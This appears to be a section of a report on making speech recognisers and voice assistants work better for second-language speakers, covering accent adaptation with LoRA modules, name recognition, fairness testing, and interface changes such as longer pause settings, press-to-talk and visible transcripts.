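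## Training and testing recognisers for non-native speech

Metzger and colleagues found that four years of new recognisers did not reliably narrow the accent gap, so developers will probably have to work on the gap directly to narrow it. They can collect more accented recordings, retrain an existing recogniser on them, adapt it to one user's voice or give it a list of names the user is likely to say. These remedies act only on recognition, so an assistant that cuts people off also needs a change to its endpointer.

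### More speakers before more hours

Common Voice is a large collection of speech that volunteers recorded. In one labelled version, nearly 70% of the speech is US English, around 25% is the English of England, and about 5% is in all other accents (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*).

The study tested how best to use a limited amount of recording time. The researchers trained recognisers on American speakers and tested them on six L2 speakers from L2-ARCTIC, measuring character error rate, which is like WER but counts letters instead of words. With five hours of training speech, the error rate was 17.3% when the speech came from five people and 15.7% when it came from 15. Training on more speech from one person, up to 40 hours, kept improving recognition of American speech, but the error rate for L2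 speakers stayed at about 20%.

Replacing up to four of the 20 American speakers in the training set with people from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand made little difference. All the added accents were native, with one speaker each, so the experiment doesn't show that variety of accent is unimportant, or whether adding Vietnamese speakers would help Vietnamese users. Its training sets were also tiny by commercial standards.

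### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning means training an existing recogniser further on a smaller, more specific set of recordings. It takes far less data than starting again, but it can make the recogniser worse at what it already does well. Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned the compact Whisper small model on L2-ARCTIC. WER fell by 1.6 percentage points on L2 speech but rose by 2.1 points on audiobooks read by native speakers.

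Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits this damage by leaving the original recogniser alone and training a small correction to it. A recogniser stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning of a table *W*₀ with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can change a million numbers. LoRA freezes the table and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

If *B* has 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 1,000 columns, training sets only 32,000 numbers, about 3% of the original million. The factor α controls the strength of the correction. Developers can store the correction as a small file, swap it for another or remove it.

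Bagat and colleagues trained a separate LoRA module for each of the six accents in L2-ARCTIC, using under three hours of speech per accent. These modules adjusted the part of Whisper that analyses sound, while one shared module adjusted the part that produces words. The test speakers and sentences did not appear in the training data.

| Method | WER, L2 speakers | WER, native speakers |
|---|---|---|
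| Whisper small, unchanged | 13.77% | 5.78% |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.21% | 7.90% |
| One LoRA module for all accents | 12.32% | 6.32% |
| Accent-specific modules, averaged | 11.77% | 5.81% |

The accent-specific modules removed about 15% of the errors on L2 speech at almost no cost to native speakers. Most of that gain came from training on L2 speech at all, since a single shared module got within about half a point. (In a second set-up, which adapted more of Whisper's tables, the single module did much worse, at 13.48%, and the accent-specific ones again reached 11.77%.)

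A larger recogniser might help more than any of these modules. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 5.4% in McGuire's test, which used the easier sentences from the same collection. Modules are more attractive where a large model won't fit, such as on a phone.

### Which accent does the speaker have?

In their main test, Bagat and colleagues gave all six accent modules, including one for Korean, equal weight for every speaker, so the system did not have to identify the speaker's first language. Supplying the correct accent improved the results further, most of all when that accent's module got half the weight and the other five shared the rest. But the correct module alone did worse than the equal mixture, perhaps because it was trained on only three speakers and learned too much about their voices.

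The researchers always supplied the correct label, so the effect of a wrong guess is unknown. An assistant would have to guess from a few words, and giving half the weight to the wrong module could well be worse than not guessing.

Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, removed the need for an accent label by giving each module a type of sound, such as vowels or consonants like *p* and *t*. They divided the modules this way because people with different first languages often change the same sounds. When the researchers left one accent out of the training data and tested on it, WER averaged 9.98%, compared with 11.38% for a single LoRA module, and it was lower for all six accents.

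This system has to predict the type of sound instead. The model that guided it identified the type correctly in only 36% of short slices of L2 speech, compared with about 17% by chance. The training also let the system learn its own way of choosing modules. The gain may therefore come partly from having six modules rather than from dividing them by sound. A comparison with a system that assigns sounds to modules at random could test this.

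Accent labels are also crude. In *Speaking of accent*, Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) examined 22 speech-technology papers from 2022 that discussed accent and found that none defined it. Ten grouped speakers by region or nationality, eight as native or non-native, and four by first language. "Indian English" can cover a Hindi speaker, a Tamil speaker and someone who grew up speaking English. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) used speakers' own descriptions of their accents, simplified by a linguist, and stresses that the resulting labels are not definitive. A module trained on a broad label may not work particularly well for anyone the label covers.

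### When beginners lose out

Accent labels also don't show how well someone speaks English. Sun, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR*, used spontaneous speech from learners graded from A2 (elementary) to C1 (advanced) on the European CEFR scale. The unmodified Whisper small model got nearly 17% of words wrong for A2 speakers and under 8% for C1 speakers.

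Ordinary LoRA training lowered the overall word error rate from 10.2% to 9.2%, but raised the A2 speakers' error rate by about a fifth. These speakers contributed only 2.7% of the words in the collection, so the increase hardly affected the average. Much of it came from inserted words. In one set of A2 recordings, 224 of the 295 insertions were "and", perhaps because the recogniser had learned to transcribe hesitations that way. In a request to an assistant, an extra "and" could put rice and wine on a shopping list instead of rice wine.

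Sun and colleagues then trained the recogniser to predict the speaker's level as well as the words. They also supplemented the limited A2 speech with copies that had short spans of time and bands of frequency blanked out. These changes lowered the overall WER to 7.2% and cut the A2 speakers' rate by about six percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA.

Fewer than half of the unchanged recogniser's errors were substitutions. The rest were missing or added words, which the researchers associate with pauses, fillers and hesitation. L2-ARCTIC's read sentences contain few such disfluencies, so better accuracy on them may not carry over to people composing a request as they speak.

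Results from real conversations are more mixed. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, used the Edinburgh recordings, with 26 accent groups, some of them native. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the average error across all training recordings, so large groups count most. The researchers added an objective that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error:

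$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} = \max_{g}\, \mathcal{L}_g$$

They combined this with the ordinary objective and two others intended to stop the recogniser relying on misleading patterns.

| Recogniser | Training | Average WER across groups | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | none | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Whisper large | ordinary | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Whisper large | combined | 24.1% | 30.8 points |
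| Seamless medium | none | 67.2% | 42.5 points |
| Seamless medium | ordinary | 40.5% | 50.8 points |
| Seamless medium | combined | 29.0% | 29.0 points |

The combined method lowered Whisper's average error rate but did not narrow the gap. For Seamless, a multilingual model from Meta, ordinary fine-tuning widened the gap and the combined method narrowed it. The starting gap was above 100 points, which is possible only if the recogniser inserted many words nobody said, so some of the improvement may come from fewer inserted words rather than better recognition of accents.

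### Getting names right

If a recogniser drops the "a" from "send a message to Agnieszka", the rest of the sentence makes up for it. If it gets the name wrong, nothing else in the sentence identifies the recipient. *Beyond WER*, a study from the Indian language-learning company Stimuler, therefore measures names separately, using entity recall:

$$\text{entity recall} = \frac{\text{names transcribed correctly}}{\text{names spoken}}$$

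It applies the same measure to fillers such as "um". The researchers trained a LoRA module for each of three regions on 10,000 utterances from the company's logs. They used simple text filters to find utterances likely to contain names, for example by looking for capital letters in the middle of a sentence. For comparison, they trained other modules on randomly chosen utterances.

| Recogniser | India | Indonesia | Latin America |
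|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, the company's previous recogniser | 53.6% | 55.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, unchanged | 65.3% | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Whisper, unchanged | 78.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen with modules, random utterances | 74.4% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen with modules, name-rich utterances | 79.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% |

The improvement is 26 to 29 points over the company's previous recogniser but only one to five over Whisper. In India, the module trained on random utterances did worse than Whisper. Choosing name-rich utterances added 2.8 to 4.2 points according to the paper's statistical tests, though its table implies about five for India. That is a useful gain for a method that needs only a text search and about six hours of training per region on one graphics processor.

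Filler recall rose from under 5% with the previous recogniser to between 76% and 86%. A language learner may want to see every "um", whereas an assistant mostly needs the words the speaker intended. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) warns that recognisers may replace a learner's actual words with the presumed correct form, which spoils a transcript for a teacher but could help an assistant understand a request for "celsi degree".

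Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reference transcripts because human annotators had made mistakes with unfamiliar local foods and bands. People checked only 250 utterances per region, so the scores partly measure agreement with Gemini. Prinos and colleagues point out that how well listeners understand an accent depends on their experience with it. The annotators' mistakes illustrate that this also applies to people who write reference transcripts.

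Assistants can also use information already on the phone. In contextual biasing, the recogniser receives a list of likely words, such as the user's contacts, and favours them when they fit the sound. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) tested this on YouTube recordings. With a list of only the right words, one method based on Whisper cut the error rate on those words from 48.1% to 5.7%. Overall WER fell only from 5.8% to 4.9% because the words were so rare, so a developer looking only at WER would hardly notice the improvement on them.

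Most names in a real contact list are not the ones the user is saying. When 250 irrelevant words were added to the list, the Whisper-based method's error rate on the relevant words rose only to 6.7%, but that of VibeVoice-ASR, a language model that takes audio, rose from 4.2% to 27.9%. A list that lacks the spoken word can also increase errors. On recordings of company earnings calls, 250 irrelevant entries raised the Whisper-based method's error rate on rare words from 18.7% to 29.0%. An assistant asked to play a singer's music might therefore call a colleague instead. Entity recall alone would miss some of these errors because it doesn't penalise names that nobody said.

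*Peeking Into The Future For Contextual Biasing* (Selvakumar, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a Samsung study, used a similar list to cut errors on names in audiobooks by up to half. Neither study tested L2 speakers separately. A short list ought to help them, because a rough pronunciation may still be closer to the right contact's name than to any other. But the list contains only spellings, so it may not solve the problem with names such as "Xi".

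### Adapting to one voice

Adapting a recogniser to an individual avoids accent labels, but it requires correctly transcribed recordings of that person. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (Roll, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that needs no retraining, in which Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal model receives up to 12 transcribed examples, about 50 seconds of speech, before each new recording.

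Twelve examples lowered the word error rate from 2.0% to 1.5% for US speakers, but only from 6.5% to 6.2% for the L2-ARCTIC speakers, who started with more errors. For the Mandarin speakers among them, it rose slightly, from 7.4% to 7.7%. A single example raised the L2-ARCTIC speakers' rate to 10.5%. In another collection, the rate for native Spanish speakers living in the United States fell further, from 12.7% to 9.3%, but much of that drop came from one person with a very high error rate.

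Longer training doesn't necessarily make a personal module the best choice. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (Katkov and Liotta, 2026) compared personal modules, each trained on about 17 minutes of speech from one Common Voice contributor, with a single module trained on many contributors' pooled recordings. Among the tenth of contributors whom Whisper medium recognised worst, the pooled module lowered WER by 6.7 points and the personal ones by 5.1. Among the best-recognised fifth, the reductions were 0.5 and 0.1 points.

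The pooled module had more training speech in total, so personal pronunciation may still matter. The researchers also identified the worst-recognised contributors from the same recordings they used to measure the gains, which probably exaggerates the benefit of both methods. Even so, a company might get most of the improvement without keeping a separate voice model for every customer.

Personal adaptation has worked much better for people with speech disabilities, who often start with far higher error rates. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), training on 1.4 hours of speech from one person with dysarthria, a motor speech disorder, cut the recogniser's WER for that person from over 100% to 15.8%. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) cites earlier work in which three or four minutes of speech were enough for most participants. Error rates for L2 speakers have less room to fall,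 and these speakers' pronunciation may change as they learn, which would make an old profile outdated.

A voice profile also raises privacy questions. It can identify a person, may reveal where they come from, and on a shared speaker could include the voices of guests who never agreed to it. Training on the user's own machine reduces the risk. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a researcher who adapted a recogniser to his own European Portuguese speech on one consumer computer, without sending data to outside servers. The recogniser's word error rate was 12.4%. Few users could do this themselves, so a company would have to build it into the product.

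### What an average hides

Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% for 90% of speakers and 15% for the other 10%, and everyone says the same number of words. The overall WER is:

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 6\%$$

Suppose 90% of the words in a test set come from one group of speakers, with a word error rate (WER) of 5%, and 10% come from another group, with a WER of 15%. The overall WER is 6%, close to what most of the speakers get. If errors were independent, 23% of the larger group's five-word commands would contain an error, compared with 56% of the smaller group's. If an update then lowered the larger group's WER to 4% and raised the smaller group's to 20%, the overall WER would still improve to 5.6%.

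Real recognisers can have a similar spread. Katkov and Liotta found that Whisper small's WER averaged 7.9% across Common Voice contributors but exceeded 15% for about one in ten. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), which tested American ethnic groups rather than L2 speakers, reports that removing a small part of a speech model lowered its overall WER from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers, already the highest, from 27.2% to 28.1%.

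The average also depends on how much each group talks. If the badly served 10% became discouraged and spoke only 3% of the words, the overall WER in the first example would fall from 6% to 5.3% even though the recogniser hadn't changed.

### A test a developer could run

A useful test would group people by first language and by proficiency, and include native speakers doing the same tasks. Each group needs enough people to tell a group difference from ordinary variation between individuals. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers per group:

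$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the gap the test should detect, σ is the standard deviation between speakers, and the two *z* values set the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. For typical risks, a 10-point gap and a standard deviation of 15 points, the formula gives about 35 people. Detecting a five-point gap takes four times as many. L2-ARCTIC has only four speakers per first language, and recording each of them for longer would not make up for having too few.

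Three first languages at two levels of English, plus a native group, would require about 245 people. They should compose their own requests from pictures, as participants did in Dublin, and some requests should include names from their own contacts. As in the SRI test, the microphone should stay open longer than usual. The developer could then play the recordings to each new version of the assistant and measure several things:

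| Measure | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| WER | wrong, missing or added words |
| Names recognised, and names inserted wrongly | a call to the wrong person |
| Cut-off rate, with the delay after the last word | lost requests, or fewer cut-offs at the cost of a long wait |
| Task success | an alarm at the wrong time despite a nearly perfect transcript |

Herron and colleagues recommend calculating each speaker's error rate first and then averaging across speakers, so that talkative people don't dominate the result. They also advise checking that the groups' recordings are of similar quality. When groups are small, they suggest leaving out extreme speakers so that the results better represent the group. That makes sense for research on accent, but a company should report those speakers separately, because they are also customers.

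*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes reporting results by group as common practice among fairness researchers. Product developers should report the worst group's result next to the average for every measure, since the group with the most misrecognised words may not be the one cut off most often. Some group will always come last, partly by chance, so it would be sensible to record new speakers from that group before training a module for them.

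## Designing the interaction for accent and fluency differences

Even a much better recogniser will get some words wrong, and it won't stop the assistant from cutting speakers off. Changes to the interface can give speakers more time and make mistakes easier to spot and quicker to fix. Most of the support for these changes comes from interviews and preference studies, which are better evidence of what people want than of how many more requests would succeed.

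### More time to speak

The most direct remedy for cut-offs is a setting for how long the assistant waits. Apple introduced one, Siri Pause Time, for people with speech disabilities, as Voicebot reported in *Apple Debuts Siri Pause Time, iPhone Live Captions* (2022). The table compares descriptions from Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 26, Amazon's *Turn Adaptive Listening On or Off*, Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*.

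| Product | How to get more time | Where to find it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Choose a Default, Longer or Longest pause | Accessibility settings | Longer wait after every request |
| Alexa and Alexa+ | Turn on Adaptive Listening | Accessibility settings | May slow the conversation |
| Gemini Live | Tap Hold, which turns off the microphone | Main screen | The user has to tap again to resume |
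| ChatGPT Voice | Ask it to wait | No setting needed | Long pauses can still trigger a reply |

Neither Google nor OpenAI lists a setting for pause length. Gemini Live has a switch called "Interrupt Live responses", but it controls whether the user can interrupt Gemini by talking.

iPhone Life's *How to Change Siri Voice Response Time* puts Siri's three settings at roughly two, three and four seconds. These estimates are hard to square with Apple's own research on people who stammer, in which the standard endpointer had a median delay of 0.45 seconds. The magazine may have included the time Siri takes to prepare an answer.

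Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice*, written shortly before iOS 27 came out, also lists Siri's pause setting under Accessibility. Someone who has worked in English for ten years and sometimes searches for a word has little reason to look there. Amazon says Adaptive Listening is for people who benefit from a slower conversation, which describes many L2 speakers, but it too is an accessibility setting. Alexa's speaking rate is among the ordinary voice settings, and users can also change it by saying "speak slower", according to Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses*. Amazon could put Adaptive Listening in the same place.

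Whether a longer wait is worth having depends on how often the assistant cuts the person off. Suppose the wait adds *d* seconds to each request and reduces the share of requests cut off by *r*. If each cut-off costs the speaker *c* seconds, the longer wait saves time when:

$$r \times c > d$$

In Apple's study, the smallest increase in the threshold lowered the cut-off rate for people who stammer from 23.8% to 4.9% and added 1.22 seconds to the median delay. This increase would save them time overall if each cut-off wasted more than about 6.5 seconds, and repeating the wake word and the whole command could easily take that long. The next increase would save more time only if each cut-off wasted more than about 22 seconds.

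The same endpointer cut off 3% of requests from the general population. If the same delay were added for these users and prevented every cut-off, they would still save time only if each cut-off had wasted more than 40 seconds. This helps explain why the native speakers in Dublin complained about the wait while the Mandarin speakers wanted more time. The calculation leaves out frustration, which could make a longer wait worthwhile for someone who would otherwise give up.

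### Press-to-talk and signs of listening

With press-to-talk, the speaker holds a button while talking and releases it when finished. The assistant doesn't have to infer when the request is over, so the speaker can pause for as long as they need and still get a quick answer. The button also replaces the wake word, which the Mandarin speakers in Dublin often had trouble with.

Before iOS 27, Siri kept listening for as long as the user held the button, according to MacRumors. Apple's current *iPhone User Guide* tells people to hold the side button to activate Siri but doesn't mention holding it while they talk. Non-native speakers could therefore miss one of the simplest ways to avoid being cut off.

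Google offers something similar for dictation on Macs. Users hold the Fn key and speak, and Gemini removes fillers and applies mid-sentence corrections (Friedman and Zhou, 2026, *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities*). Someone who says "fifty, no, fifteen" should get only "fifteen". Android Authority reported that Google has tested letting phone users lock Gemini's microphone open with a long press. It also found that voice search in the Google app was submitting queries as soon as people paused, and Google has tested a fix.

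L2 speakers aren't the only people who want a push-to-talk button. In *URGENT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, someone who uses ChatGPT to invent fictional worlds asked for one because an earlier voice mode kept replying when they paused to think.

OpenAI has since released GPT-Live, a full-duplex voice model. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that ChatGPT now waits when someone pauses to think. People in its tests strongly preferred GPT-Live to the previous voice mode after conversations of five to ten minutes, but OpenAI doesn't report separate results for L2 speakers. On its help page, OpenAI still warns about long pauses and recommends a separate dictation feature for people who want to check and edit their words before sending them.

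The main disadvantage of press-to-talk is that it needs a free hand and a device within reach. A cook with wet hands can't use it, and neither can someone calling across the room to a smart speaker. It would work best as an option alongside the wake word.

A light or a live transcript can show whether the microphone is still open. Without one, a person who resumes after a long pause may say the most important word to a device that has stopped listening. GPT-Live sometimes says "mhmm" to show that it is following, which works without a screen, but a non-native speaker searching for a word might find this distracting or take it as a hint to hurry. A short tone when the microphone closes would be less intrusive.

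### Showing what the assistant heard

The Mandarin speakers in Dublin valued the phone's transcript because it showed them which word had gone wrong. Several current products hide the user's words or show them too late. Siri stopped displaying them by default in iOS 14 to keep its new interface small, according to MacRumors' *How to Get Siri to Transcribe Your Requests in iOS 14*. In iOS 27, people can turn on "Always Show Request" in Siri's ordinary settings (Apple, *iPhone User Guide*). L2 speakers would benefit if Apple turned this setting on by default, or at least offered it during Siri setup.

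ChatGPT Voice displays its own replies during the conversation but adds the user's words to the chat only afterwards. Gemini Live has optional captions and provides a transcript when the chat ends. A transcript that appears afterwards may explain a mistake, but it comes too late to stop the assistant from acting on a misheard request, such as by setting the wrong alarm.

OpenAI also warns that its voice transcripts may not exactly match what people said. With an audio-native model, the transcript may come from a separate process, so the screen could show "fifteen" while the model acts on "fifty". Displaying the planned action as well, such as "Alarm in 50 minutes", is safer. This would also reveal a mistake in interpretation, such as an alarm set for 15:00 instead of in 15 minutes.

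*Who's That Player?* (2026) tested this idea with spoken questions about sport in extended reality (augmented or virtual reality). When the system showed how it had interpreted a question, people used explicitly corrective language more often (*p* = .039), probably because seeing the misunderstanding made it easier to say what was wrong. This difference in how people phrased follow-up questions doesn't establish that they got the right answer sooner.

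A screen is little use to a driver, and reading also takes effort in a second language. A smart speaker can include the important detail in its spoken reply, for example "alarm in fifteen minutes, at 6:45". Hearing both the duration and the time gives the user a second chance to notice an error. The reply takes slightly longer for everyone, but users don't have to answer it.

### Correcting one word

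One Mandarin speaker told Wu and colleagues that after getting the time for the wrong city, a user should only have to emphasise the city's name. Composing and pronouncing the whole question again gives an L2 speaker more chances to hesitate or be misunderstood.

Assistants built on language models can accept much shorter corrections. In an example from *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025), a user says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40". The assistant has to keep track of the original request and have the banking software change the existing transfer instead of creating another. Similarly, if "no, fifteen" created a new alarm instead of changing the existing one, the cook would have one alarm in 15 minutes and another in 50.

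The assistant doesn't need to determine whether the user misspoke or the recogniser made a mistake. This helps L2 speakers, who often can't tell either.

If the speaker's accent caused the error, repeating the word may not fix it. Suppose the assistant has set an alarm for 50 minutes and hears the correction "no, fifteen" as "no, fifty". A speaker would not correct fifty to fifty, so the assistant should rule out that number and consider the next most likely one. It could also display 15 and 50 so the speaker can tap the right one instead of repeating the word.

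According to MacRumors, earlier versions of Siri let users tap the transcript to edit it and choose from alternatives under the heading "Maybe you said". In the iOS 14 *iPhone User Guide*, Apple also suggested repeating the request and spelling out the word Siri had misunderstood. Typing works regardless of accent, unlike spelling aloud, which a Dublin participant tried with Google Assistant without success.

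Voice assistants have often left users to start repairs. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed older adults at home for a month and recorded 632 errors. The assistant tried to recover from 29 of them, while users tried in 65% of cases. When each string of related errors was counted as one problem, there were 346 problems, and 186 remained unresolved. Older adults differ from L2 speakers in many ways, but the study shows how much of the repair work can fall to the user.

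An assistant can do more of that work by asking about words it is unsure of. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) tested a system that marks doubtful parts of a transcript and asks the speaker about them. On one set of noisy recordings, its questions still produced about 60% of the usual improvement when it had misidentified the cause of the error. But it never asked about errors it hadn't marked. In each run on AESRC, a collection of accented English, 266 utterances contained such errors, and their transcripts stayed essentially the same. The recogniser may be confident and wrong, so clarifying questions can't replace a visible transcript.

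### Choices when a word is missing

A Mandarin speaker in Dublin suggested that if someone asked to convert Celsius to "another temperature unit", the assistant could list the possible units. Current language models could probably infer that the person meant Fahrenheit. Listing options is more useful when several answers are plausible, such as when two contacts have similar names.

Participants in Wenzel and Kaufman's study similarly wanted an assistant to ask only for the missing time when it had understood most of a request for a lunch reminder. They also suggested that it offer options, such as 10 a.m. or 10 p.m., so that the user wouldn't have to repeat the phrase.

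Offering choices can also teach the speaker a word. Wu and colleagues propose that assistants use words in their replies that users can then repeat, an effect psychologists call priming. An assistant that asks "Fahrenheit or kelvin?" supplies both the missing word and its pronunciation. Long spoken lists are hard to remember, especially in a second language, so a smart speaker should probably offer only two or three choices. It should also accept "neither" as an answer.

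### Mixing languages

Speakers who can't find a word in English sometimes know it in another language. The Dublin participant who said "Mòzhātè" had named the right composer, and an assistant that accepted code-mixing could have played the music. One of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants complained that his assistant always interpreted mixed commands as English, and suggested that it could offer to switch to the regional language he was using. Another, who mixed Spanish and English when dictating, would have been happy with an assistant that understood "a little bit" of Spanish.

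Switching languages helps someone who wants to continue in the other language, but it doesn't help with a command that mixes the two. If the assistant switched entirely to Mandarin to recognise "Mòzhātè" (Mozart) in "play Mòzhātè", it might misrecognise "play". For requests like this, it needs to recognise both languages in the same sentence.

A bilingual assistant could also make use of asides. If a speaker muttered "what's that" in Mandarin, the assistant could recognise that they were stuck and either wait or offer the word.

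Each additional language a recogniser accepts adds words that it could confuse with English ones. It could even mistake strongly accented English for another language. When ChatGPT guesses the wrong language, OpenAI's remedy is for users to open the voice settings and choose the language they speak most often. That instruction is ambiguous for a Mandarin speaker who always uses English with ChatGPT. "The language you want to use here" would be clearer, with an option to add a second language.

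### Which repairs people prefer

*The effect of interaction language on preferences for communication repair strategies* (Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol, 2025) examined what people want an assistant to do after a misunderstanding. The study compared native speakers using Arabic with people using English as a second language. It presented repair strategies in pairs to 99 participants and asked which they preferred.

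Both groups liked apologies and direct requests to repeat. The L2 English users more strongly preferred confirmations, such as "Did you mean fifteen minutes?", which Alghamdi and colleagues attribute to their linguistic limitations. This makes sense, since a speaker can answer a confirmation with "yes" or "no" instead of composing another sentence. The native Arabic speakers more strongly preferred explanations of what had gone wrong, though participants' comments suggested that this depended on the context and the explanation's timing.

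The comparison involved two interface languages and no native English speakers, so it doesn't establish how native and L2 speakers of English differ. Preferences also don't measure success. People liked requests to repeat, for example, but repetition may not help if the recogniser misrecognises the same word again.

Confirming every request would be tiresome, so assistants should confirm only requests they are unsure about and actions that are hard to reverse. Gemini Live lets users undo some actions. This is quicker than confirming for a calendar entry, but it doesn't help once a message has reached the wrong person. Siri has a setting that sends messages without confirmation, and L2 speakers should probably leave it off.

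OpenAI requires users to approve certain actions on the screen rather than by voice. A misheard "yes" therefore can't authorise those actions, but the user has to stop and look at the screen.

### Shifting blame and affirming identity

Some repairs are meant to reduce the emotional harm of an error as well as fix the request. Wenzel and Kaufman asked each participant to write six messages they would like to receive after a misunderstanding, four of them affirming. They based three proposals on these messages and psychological research.

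They recommend redirecting blame to the assistant, which would apologise for its mistake or explain it. One participant wrote a message that began "I might have misheard you" and then offered the closest matches. Both native and L2 speakers in the study by Alghamdi and colleagues favoured apologies, so this is probably the easiest proposal to adopt. But a long explanation would be harder work for an L2 listener, and the L2 speakers liked explanations less than the native speakers did.

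An accurate explanation of why a request failed can be very useful. One Dublin participant would have known that pronunciation wasn't the problem if the assistant had said, "I understood Katy Perry, but I can't play that song on this speaker."

Cultural sensitivity includes recognising more names from outside the English-speaking world, which Wenzel and Kaufman want developers to prioritise. It also affects the wording of messages. A Korean American participant said praise in Korea tends to be about what someone does, while Americans more often praise the person. She would have liked an assistant to say it was glad she was exploring healthy food, but "you're such a loving person" would have put her off.

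Wenzel and Kaufman suggest that when a voice assistant makes an error, it could affirm a part of the user's identity that the error doesn't involve. For example, an assistant that can't find a song could compliment the user's taste in music. They advise against praising the identity involved in the error, such as the user's language or ethnicity, because this may make people feel further from their ideal selves. They also recommend doing this only occasionally, since affirmations seem to work best when people don't notice them and frequent ones may provoke resistance.

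Several participants disliked the idea. One thought that personal comments from a machine could be "very agitating", and another found it strange for a corporation to claim to be listening. Designing messages to go unnoticed also raises an ethical problem, because a company would be using what it knows about customers, without telling them, to make them feel better about a product that works badly for them.

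Wenzel and Kaufman published the three proposals in 2024 without having tested them, and called for an evaluation before companies used them. They cite earlier work in which people rated assistants as more intelligent and likeable when they accepted blame and apologised sincerely. That work didn't focus on multicultural users, and a likeable assistant won't necessarily protect anyone's self-esteem.

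Wenzel's earlier experiment on errors and self-esteem is a good model for testing the proposals. Researchers could give native and L2 speakers the same errors, each followed by a randomly chosen message that simply reports the error, accepts blame or includes an affirmation. A smaller drop in self-esteem after one type of message would be much better evidence for that message than people's opinions of messages they had written themselves.

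### Automatic tailoring or the same controls for everyone

Wu and colleagues suggest that an assistant should tailor the interaction when it identifies someone as a non-native speaker. For example, it might wait longer and give the speaker more chances to clarify. The alternative is to give everyone the same controls and let them choose.

The best argument for automatic tailoring is that people won't change a setting they don't know about. An L2 speaker who blames their pronunciation for every failure won't look for a pause setting, and may not understand its description if they find it. Automatic tailoring would help them from the first request.

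However, a detector will misclassify some people. Suppose 200 of an assistant's 1,000 users are L2 speakers, and the detector classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would identify 180 L2 speakers and miss 20, but it would also label 80 native speakers as non-native. Nearly a third of the people labelled non-native would therefore be native speakers, probably including many with accents that differ from the standard ones.

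Even a perfect accent detector would be a poor way to decide how long the assistant should wait before replying, because accent and fluency are separate. The assistant would make fluent second-language speakers wait unnecessarily and would still cut off hesitant native speakers.

The harm from a wrong guess also depends on what the assistant changes. Showing an unneeded transcript does little harm, and a longer wait is annoying. Simplifying the answers would be much worse, since it could deprive people of information because of how they sound. An assistant that announced "I'll speak more slowly for you" could insult a fluent speaker, much as a stranger could by saying the same thing.

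A stored label would carry much the same privacy risks as a personal voice profile, since it could reveal that someone is probably an immigrant. Some of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants considered comments about their cultural heritage an invasion of privacy. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the label on the device and deleting it quickly, but it could avoid the label altogether by having the assistant respond to what the speaker does.

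If someone continues the same sentence just after the assistant starts to answer, the assistant has probably cut them off. After this happens two or three times, the assistant could ask, "Shall I wait longer when you pause?" A native speaker who stammers and an L2 speaker looking for a word would get the same offer, and the assistant wouldn't need to know why either of them had paused.

This approach would sometimes misread the situation, because people also talk over an assistant when they have changed their minds. On a shared device, a longer wait would affect the whole household unless the assistant could tell voices apart, which again involves storing information about people's voices. An easy way to reverse the change, such as saying "answer faster", would limit the harm. Asking users first also seems better than adapting silently, because an assistant whose timing changes for no apparent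 reason is hard to get used to.

The case for giving everyone the same controls is stronger, provided that companies don't bury them in a menu. They could ask everyone about pauses and transcripts during set-up, in each person's chosen language, and ask again when the assistant has probably cut someone off. Native speakers who dislike waiting could keep the shorter pause. Detecting accents may still be worthwhile inside the recogniser, where it can improve the transcript without changing how the assistant treats the speaker.

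### One request, redesigned

One Dublin participant paused twice while asking Google Assistant to convert 32 degrees to "another system", and the request failed. Suppose the same person tries again on a phone with the features described above.

They hold down a button while they speak, so neither pause can end the request. Their words appear on the screen as they go, which also shows that the microphone is open. The language model infers that "another system" probably means Fahrenheit. But the recogniser has wrongly transcribed the number as "twenty-two", so the phone reads out and displays that 22 °C is 71.6 °F.

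The speaker sees which number is wrong and says "no, thirty-two". The phone apologises briefly, changes only that number and replies that 32 degrees Celsius is 89.6 degrees Fahrenheit. The speaker has now read and heard the word they couldn't remember, and can use it next time.

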